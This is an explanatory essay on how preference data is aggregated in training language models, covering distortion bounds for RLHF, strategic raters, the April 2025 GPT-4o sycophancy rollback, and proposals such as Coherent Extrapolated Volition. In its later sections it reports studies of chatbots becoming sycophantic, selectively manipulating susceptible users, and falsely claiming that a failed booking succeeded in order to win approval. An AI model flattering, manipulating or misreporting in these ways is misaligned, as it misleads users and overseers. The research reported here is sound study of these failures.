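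Developers can check whether their own raters' strong preferences are more stable than their weak ones by having some items rated twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a rating budget of $5,000. If the strong preferences are more stable, they are better evidence of which answer people prefer, though they may still be about something minor, such as spelling.

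## One model for many users who care to different degrees

Even if raters' preferences are stable, a developer who trains one model for everyone has to choose between users who disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1 units of utility, while 40% prefer B by 0.9. If we can compare utilities between people, B is better on average, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. But the developer doesn't see these utilities. She asks many users which answer they prefer and trains the model to give the more popular one, A.

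### Intensity that shows up as mistakes

The winner depends on how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. This table uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a higher β means more consistent choices.

| β | Mild group picks A | Strong group picks B | A's share of all picks | Model gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 71% | 43% | B |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 38% | B |
| 16 | 83% | nearly 100% | 50% | either |
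| 50 | 99% | nearly 100% | 60% | A |

At β = 5, people with a mild preference for A pick the answer they like less so often that their votes largely cancel out, while people who strongly prefer B rarely do, so B, the better answer, wins. At β = 50, almost nobody makes a mistake, so everyone's vote counts equally and A wins because more people prefer it.

The data therefore reflect strength of feeling only when raters' choices are noisy, so raters who choose more carefully can make the model worse. Sloppy raters aren't a good solution, though, because at β = 0.5, A would get 46% of the picks, and the developer would need many more comparisons to be sure that its true share was below half.

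Noise in people's choices also indicates how strongly they feel only if everyone is about equally noisy. If the group with mild preferences chooses carefully (β = 50) and the group with strong preferences is tired and distracted (β = 1), A gets 71% of the picks.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks any number of answers by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is how often it beats another answer drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every answer separately.

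If users choose without error, each user in effect contributes the answer's position in her own ranking. An answer she likes better than 90% of the others contributes 0.9. The difference between two answers' contributions depends on how many answers she ranks between them, not on how much more she likes one than the other.

That makes the result depend on which answers the developer includes. Suppose 100 users choose without error, and A beats B by 60 to 40. The developer then adds B2, a slightly worse version of B.

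| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| B2 | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

B now comes first, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The new order happens to be better here, but adding a worse copy of A would have increased A's lead. Such shifts can easily happen in practice because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

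Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal.

### How much a method can lose

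In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a concept from voting theory called distortion to calculate how bad such outcomes can get. To find a method's distortion, we divide the average utility of the best possible choice by the average utility of the method's choice, and take the largest ratio that any population of users could produce. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best choice, while one with a distortion of 10 may give users as little as a tenth of the average utility they could have had.

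A ratio needs a meaningful zero, so Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the mild group values A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the strong group values A at 0 and B at 0.9. The averages are 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 6. If the mild group instead values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the strong group values A at 0.1 and B at 1, the averages are 0.64 and 0.94. The ratio falls to about 1.5, although each group's preference is as strong as before.

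When each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and 25 when β is 50.

The factor β/2 comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. A tiny preference of size ε raises the chance of picking the better answer by about βε/4 above one half. A preference of size 1, the largest allowed, can raise it by at most one half, because a probability can't exceed 1. Per unit of utility, a weak preference can therefore move the result β/2 times as much as the strongest one. In the first example with β = 50, the mild group had about nine times as much influence per unit of utility as the strong group. The strong group lost because it had only six times as much at stake in total.

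Gölz and colleagues show that no method can correct for this by constructing populations that look identical in the data. In an example with β = 50 and 1,000 possible answers, 19.7% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group always picks the special answer, and the second group picks the other answer 62% of the time, so the special answer wins half its comparisons overall. Ordinary answers also beat each other half the time, because each user values them equally.

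In every comparison, the two answers are now equally likely to be chosen. However many comparisons the developer collects, she can't tell which of the 1,000 answers has an average utility about 24 times that of any other.

If each user makes two or more comparisons, a method might detect that people who pick the special answer once tend to pick it again. But the same bound still applies to the standard methods, and to any other method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote.

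### RLHF and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time, rather than giving each answer a score. The bound is the best possible guarantee, but achieving it doesn't change the result in the first example. With two answers, Nash learning also picks whichever wins more often, so at β = 50 it picks A.

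When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. Gölz and colleagues could prove only an upper bound of roughly β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this bound to about β for a Borda count in which people rank all the options. It also showed that choosing the option with the most first places is much worse, because the distortion can grow exponentially with β until the number of options limits it.

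These results for RLHF assume that training can move the model to any answer. In practice, developers penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially. In an example with β = 10 and three answers, nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other two answers at 0. C beats A and B almost every time. But because of that one user, B beats C in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, while A beats C in only 2.2.

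If almost all the comparisons involve C, B gets a higher score than A. Suppose also that the starting model hardly ever produces C, and the penalty stops it from learning to. Training then pushes the model from A towards B, which is worth 1/500 as much as A on average.

For this to happen, C must be more than 20,000 times as common as either rival in the comparisons and almost absent from the model's own output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such a mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be, and its distortion is again roughly proportional to β when the comparisons match what the starting model produces. They conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ.

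That seems right about the exponential result, but a loss proportional to β can still be large. All these figures are also for the worst possible population, so a developer can't learn from them how much her own users are losing.

### When every comparison is correct

Gölz and colleagues rely on noise for some information about intensity. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider the case without noise. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies learned in its initial training. Further training determines which strategy the model uses for each question, but the model can't recognise every question well enough to pick the ideal strategy.

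Here the questions take the place of voters, so the problem arises even if all the raters agree. Suppose a model can't tell three questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them.

| Value of the answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick strategy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Careful strategy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Eccentric strategy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

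A strategy gets two points for each question where it ranks first and one for each where it ranks second. The careful strategy is never the best on any question, but it is by far the best overall. RLHF picks the quick strategy because it narrowly ranks first on two questions, and its disastrous result on the third lowers its score no more than any other last place would.

Zhao and colleagues prove that any method using only comparisons can fail in this way, even with unlimited data and no errors. The possible loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

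They also tested whether raters would penalise careful reasoning. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater. In a substantial majority of cases, it chose the answer that didn't include checking or revision of earlier steps. Human raters might judge differently, but checking does look like wasted effort when the answer was right anyway.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise in raters' choices can solve the problem. A developer can't verify that raters make more mistakes when they care less, and would need to know exactly how the two are related. If the chance of picking an answer were proportional to its utility, instead of following the usual exponential formula, the loss could still grow with the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about collecting a few cardinal judgements, for instance by having raters flag especially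 bad answers. In voting theory, such judgements can keep distortion below a fixed limit even if their number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

### One question per user, or two

A more recent result seems to contradict all this. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per user is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, even if users never make mistakes.

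Each answer is described by a list of its qualities, such as accuracy and warmth, and each user by how much she values each quality. The developer asks every user to choose between a random pair of answers, then averages the differences in these qualities between the picked and rejected answers. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy will tend to pick the more accurate answer, so her average difference will be mostly in accuracy. Averaging over everyone gives the population's average priorities, which the developer can use to work out the best answer to any question.

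This works because Ge and colleagues scale every user's list of priorities to length one. Someone who barely prefers A to B must then care about qualities on which A and B hardly differ, and other comparisons will show which qualities those are. As with equal budgets in quadratic voting, the result can't show that one user cares more than another overall. The developer must also be able to produce pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of qualities, which may be hard.

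One comparison per user can't show how much people disagree. If half of users love long answers and half hate them, long answers win half the time, just as they would if nobody cared. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user reveal the full distribution of priorities. A single question about whether one answer is better by more than some fixed amount also reveals it, but this requires finer control over the pairs of answers.

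### Giving groups different answers

A developer who can tell users apart can give each of them the answer they prefer, without knowing how strongly they feel. In the first example, giving A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the other 40% would produce an average utility of 0.42, compared with 0.36 if everyone got B.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a good result for the whole population does not guarantee a good result for any particular group within it. Their method uses account information, such as a user's settings, and extends the β/2 bound to every group on a list the developer sets in advance. The groups can overlap, which makes the task harder because a user in two groups can still get only one answer.

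One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 under the method and 1.28 under Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single coffee for that group would have given it 28% more utility than the one Nash learning chose. This loss is modest by the standards of the theory, but choosing among four coffees is an easy test.

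If group membership doesn't predict what people want, the method can't guarantee more than Nash learning can. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. For example, a model that refuses to help design weapons has to refuse all users, including those who would prefer that it help.

### When users know that intensity counts

The developer could instead ask people how strongly they prefer an answer and add up the replies, but people would have an incentive to exaggerate, as they do in score voting. If the first example had 100 users, 34 of A's 60 supporters could make A win by claiming a preference of 1 instead of 0.1.

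Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that users can also gain influence by lying in ordinary comparisons, because RLHF inherits a well-known weakness of the Borda count. When the developer added B2, B led A by 140 points to 120. If 21 of A's 60 supporters pretend to prefer B2 to B, B drops to 119 points and A wins.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods designed for raters who disagree are not strategyproof. Suppose Jonas cares only about humour and Kemi only about detail. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, and a joke scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, a method that maximises their total utility picks the balanced answer, which gives each of them 0.5.

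Jonas can do better by pretending to dislike detail as much as Kemi likes it. Their opinions about detail then cancel out, so the method picks the joke, which gives Jonas 0.75 and Kemi nothing. With more raters, a single liar can sometimes make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that none of the raters really cares about.

If a method is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, it can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average utility with k raters, or 1% with 100 raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. The first type of rule can leave everyone else with nothing, and the second produces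 no utility if both options are worthless.

To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's priorities separately and use the median for each quality. Someone who already values humour more than the median rater can't raise the median by claiming to value it even more. Their method gives raters little reason to lie and approaches the best average as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, provided training can adjust each quality independently.

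But the proof relies on the median being close to the mean, which it isn't when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the first example, the median user prefers A by 0.1, while the mean preference is for B by 0.30. The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how far anyone is from the middle, so here it gives the same answer as majority rule.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* openly removes intensity by reducing each person's priorities to a vote for or against on every question. It also considers picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, and in the first example (with each group valuing its less preferred answer at zero) its average utility would be 0.18, between A's 0.06 and B's 0.36. But Alipour and Goyal show that the rule's distortion grows in proportion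 to the number of options, because each person's favourite may be useless to everyone else.

These results show what raters could gain by lying, but not whether they actually do. Paid raters who will never use the model have little reason to lie. Companies, campaigners and users who care how a popular chatbot answers political questions have more reason to, especially once they know that strong preferences get extra weight.

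### Is average utility the right goal?

Most of these results judge a method by average utility, which assumes a particular way of comparing utility between people. Under distortion, a utility of 0.9 means the same amount for everyone, and no one's utility can exceed 1. If some users have far more at stake than this scale allows, a method with a distortion of 1 could still fail them.

An average also doesn't show how utility is distributed among users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares an answer that gives everyone 2 units with one that gives half of users 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but many people would choose the first. One way to favour it is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. With two people, the first answer then scores 4 and the second 3. Ge and colleagues consider subtracting a penalty for how much utility varies between users.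 The developer can do this only by asking questions that reveal the variation.

The Borda count's failure to register extreme preferences also has some merit. The count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Critics say this makes models bland. Siththaranjan and colleagues think the chatbot for college applicants should give more weight to the few who care a lot, but they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Fanatics could dominate the result, as they can whenever utilities are summed.

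They propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the unsafe answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points. These raters disagreed because they had different instructions, but the same approach would also lower the score of an answer that most users like and a few find appalling.

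A developer could also maximise average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose, an approach that *Algorithmic Impact* works out mathematically. Suppose 90 users prefer A by 0.2 and 10 prefer B by 0.9. A has the larger total, 18 to 9, but if nobody may lose more than 0.5 compared with the answer they prefer, the developer must choose B. The limit protects the student who needs to hear about the grant, but it also gives a veto to anyone who can convince the developer that they would lose more than 0.5. Users would therefore gain even more by exaggerating than they do when the developer simply adds up the replies.

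## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal in April 2025

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used these presses as an extra reward in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

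The update combined several changes, including the new reward, fresher data and a change in how ChatGPT used stored information about each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks whether she should quit her job tonight. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, the totals are 0.92 and 0.82, so training still favours the frank answer. Now suppose another change to the training cuts the frank answer's lead on the main reward from 0.3 to 0.15. The frank answer would still win if this were the only change, but the weighted thumbs reward favours the flattering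 answer by 0.2, so with both changes the flattering answer wins.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

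The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the model. A model trained to get thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers' unease was more informative because it came from a different source.

OpenAI said in its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

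### A verdict from 2% of users

Suppose 10,000 people use an updated chatbot. Most think it is slightly worse than the old one, but a minority love it and are more likely than the rest to press a feedback button.

| | Think it is worse | Think it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of pressing a button | 0.5% | 4.25% |
| Presses | 30 thumbs-down | 170 thumbs-up |

Only 200 people, or 2%, press anything, and 85% of them approve of the update. Among the 9,800 who press nothing, 61% think the update is worse. A smaller difference in how often people press can also cause this reversal. With a 60–40 split, most presses come from the minority if its members are more than 1.5 times as likely to press as members of the majority.

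If the 4,000 press more often because they have more at stake, like the residents who would have to drive a long way round every day, perhaps they should win. But people also press buttons out of habit, or because an answer put them in a good mood. A woman whom the chatbot talks out of quitting her job may have the most at stake, yet she may be too annoyed or distracted to press thumbs-up.

The developer could correct for who presses the thumbs buttons by asking a random sample of users whether the update was worse. If all 400 people in such a sample answered, the share who said yes would probably be between 55% and 65%, enough to show that the thumbs ratings favored the wrong version. Volunteer testers wouldn't provide this correction, since people who sign up to try new models may have different preferences from other users.

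Meta has published more detail than OpenAI about training on such reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would get a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about topics such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

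| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. To get them, Meta also changed the 99,872 messages that got no heart, and by its own measure made the chatbot less helpful. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye too soon, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

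Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That is a reasonable way to choose among signals, but it doesn't show that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users, because people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

### How people rate an AI that agrees with them

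Even if every user pressed a button, the ratings might still reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

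People who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the second experiment, added for the final version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement affected their judgement just as much. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read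 an agreeable one.

These experiments compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that condemns the user, so they can't show that people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. Nobody independently judged who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants who became more certain they were right may have been correct.

Naveed and Fain (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using four versions of an assistant. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, told two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and left the fourth unchanged. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the unchanged version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%.

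Two hundred people then discussed policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.8 with the accurate version and 4.4 with the ordinary one. They also found the accurate version less respectful, so its manner may have bothered them more than its disagreement. But the two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

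Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that sycophantic advice can still be useful. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some then discussed the decision with an AI and others decided alone. The AI raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had talked to the AI than if they had decided alone, and they were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 surveyed researchers, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

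A more sycophantic version of the AI brought people together less than the ordinary version did, though it didn't drive them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so only unusual amounts mislead them.

People in neither study rewarded an assistant for being more flattering than usual, and those in Naveed and Fain's marked it down for being franker. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings follow the same pattern, they discourage developers from making a sycophantic model more honest but shouldn't push them to make it much more sycophantic. That doesn't fit well with April 2025, when OpenAI's test users seemed to like a version that was too sycophantic. They may have used it too briefly to get tired of it, or the minority who loved it may have rated it more often.

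### Flattery for those who want it

A model trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter only some of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about this type of training. It trained a small model on thumbs ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from what they had said about themselves, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

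The users were simulated, and the researchers had written gullibility into the susceptible users' descriptions, which made them easier for the model to spot. But the result shows how a developer could miss the problem, since a test that averages over all users would find good advice 98% of the time. Training on extra safety data and filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

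Real users also give a thumbs-up to conversations that may harm people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had chosen to rate. The researchers flagged conversations that could give the user false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

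The share was well below average when users had already acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a former partner a message Claude had drafted. Many of these users said in the conversation that they regretted it. But the share was above average when users had come to believe something false. A user who still believes a conspiracy theory that the chatbot confirmed has no reason to complain, unlike one who regrets sending a message it wrote. The researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer, so the link between harm and approval may partly reflect the types of people who have such conversations.

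### Waiting for the result

A user who presses thumbs-up for advice is predicting that it will turn out well, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judged the advice. For example, a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot which one to buy. After she chooses, a second model simulates what happens, such as her discovering that the television doesn't have 8K. The rater sees this before judging the advice, so the chatbot no longer gets a better rating by falsely claiming that the television has 8K.

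Liang and colleagues used a language model as the rater during training, then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 when they made their choice, and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
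| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would have slightly preferred the chatbot that gave worse advice.

Shopping advice is easy to check because a television either has 8K or doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. The woman who asks whether to quit her job may not know for a year whether she was right, and the outcome will depend on much besides the chatbot's advice. A simulated outcome is available immediately but may be wrong about her life.

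OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. If it counted returning users, it might reward flattery again, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is hard to predict from particular answers. In their suggestions for future work, published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues called for research into training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and said chatbots could periodically check in with users.

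If the developer asked the woman three months later whether the advice had helped, she could at least take into account what happened. But many people wouldn't reply, so the developer would again have to worry that those who did might not be representative.

### When a thumbs-down is right

OpenAI defended the thumbs signal even after the rollback, writing that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." A user who runs the chatbot's code and gets an error, or who arrives at a restaurant it said was open and finds it closed, knows something that a paid rater reading the answer may not. A developer that ignored these reports might never learn about such faults. The Claude users who regretted acting on its advice also show that thumbs can register bad results that appear in time for the user to rate the answer.

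But users can report only the faults they notice. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users gave a chatbot worse feedback if it admitted that its attempt to book a ticket had failed, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. People also dislike some good answers. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised a chatbot for rightly refusing requests.

These problems are worse when a developer trains a model to avoid thumbs-down ratings than when the developer uses the ratings to choose which conversations to investigate. An engineer who reads the conversations can run a faulty program the chatbot wrote and fix the cause of the error. If another user pressed thumbs-down because the chatbot told him he owed his sister an apology, she can leave that answer alone.

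## Proposals to weight values by considered endorsement

A man who pressed thumbs-down because a chatbot told him to apologise to his sister might be glad of the advice a week later. A developer might want to give the man's later view more weight than his first reaction, and ideally to predict that view in advance. AI researchers have proposed predicting what people would want if they knew more, weighting people's desires partly by their opinions of those desires, and asking people which of two values is wiser.

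### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for an AI far more capable than any human. It opens with Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would ask for if he knew this his "volition", and thinks that someone who knows where the diamond is and simply hands Fred box A hasn't helped him.

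The proposal applies the same idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

This process would remove some desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified at his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, however much Fred hates Steve.

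Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with such predictions:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If the AI can say only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his wish has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's wish is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

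In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would weigh people's wishes rather than settle disagreements by majority vote. A wish would count for more when people hold it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and opposition would count for less when it is muddled. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

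The essay has no formula for this, but suppose each wish is weighted by its strength times its clarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that 30 out of 100 people don't care.

| | People | Strength | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, muddled wish | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Strong, clear wish | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 8 |

If we ignored clarity, the 60 would win by 12 to 8, so strength of feeling alone isn't enough for the minority to win in this example.

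Even so, the 10 might not get what they want. Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to block an agreement than to create one, and that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to do it. If our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with it, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This caution does more for a minority that wants to be left alone than for one that needs something new, such as a hospital.

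Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses animal rights as an example. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

But a small group can also have a strong, clear wish to do harm. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg about one way of reconciling people's wishes. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the other 99%, the value of failing to agree is

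$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

Hell is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for not creating it. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start the bargaining from that fallback.

Later in the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky worries that compromises like the one in the example of the 60% and the 10% could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design, and he now offers them only as suggestions for how a pleasant future might work.

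### A strong wish that its owner disowns

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong set out a research agenda for combining one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function. It starts with "partial preferences", each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong locates these preferences in people's mental models, because behaviour alone can't reveal them. For example, someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

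We can't yet read mental models from brains, so a system would have to rely on evidence such as people's answers to questions. Armstrong wants the questions to be short and fairly close to the person's experience, since a long or leading question could create the preference it is supposed to measure.

The system weights each partial preference by its intensity. It groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. It also collects meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.

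Suppose Marta's business partner has cheated her, and she wants to ruin him, a wish with a weight of 8. A long campaign against him would spoil her family life, which she wants to protect with a weight of 5. Based on these weights alone, the system would help her take revenge. But Marta also dislikes being vengeful. Armstrong doesn't say how much a meta-preference should change a weight, so let's assume that each point of disapproval cuts it by 10% and each point of approval raises it by 10%.

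| Marta's opinion of her wish for revenge | Adjusted weight of revenge | Weight of family life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | revenge |
| Mild disapproval (2 points) | 6.4 | 5 | revenge |
| Strong disapproval (6 points) | 3.2 | 5 | family life |
| Strong disapproval (6), but she also wants to stop being a pushover (3) | 5.6 | 5 | revenge |

In the last row, the system combines her two meta-preferences before applying them, leaving 3 points of disapproval.

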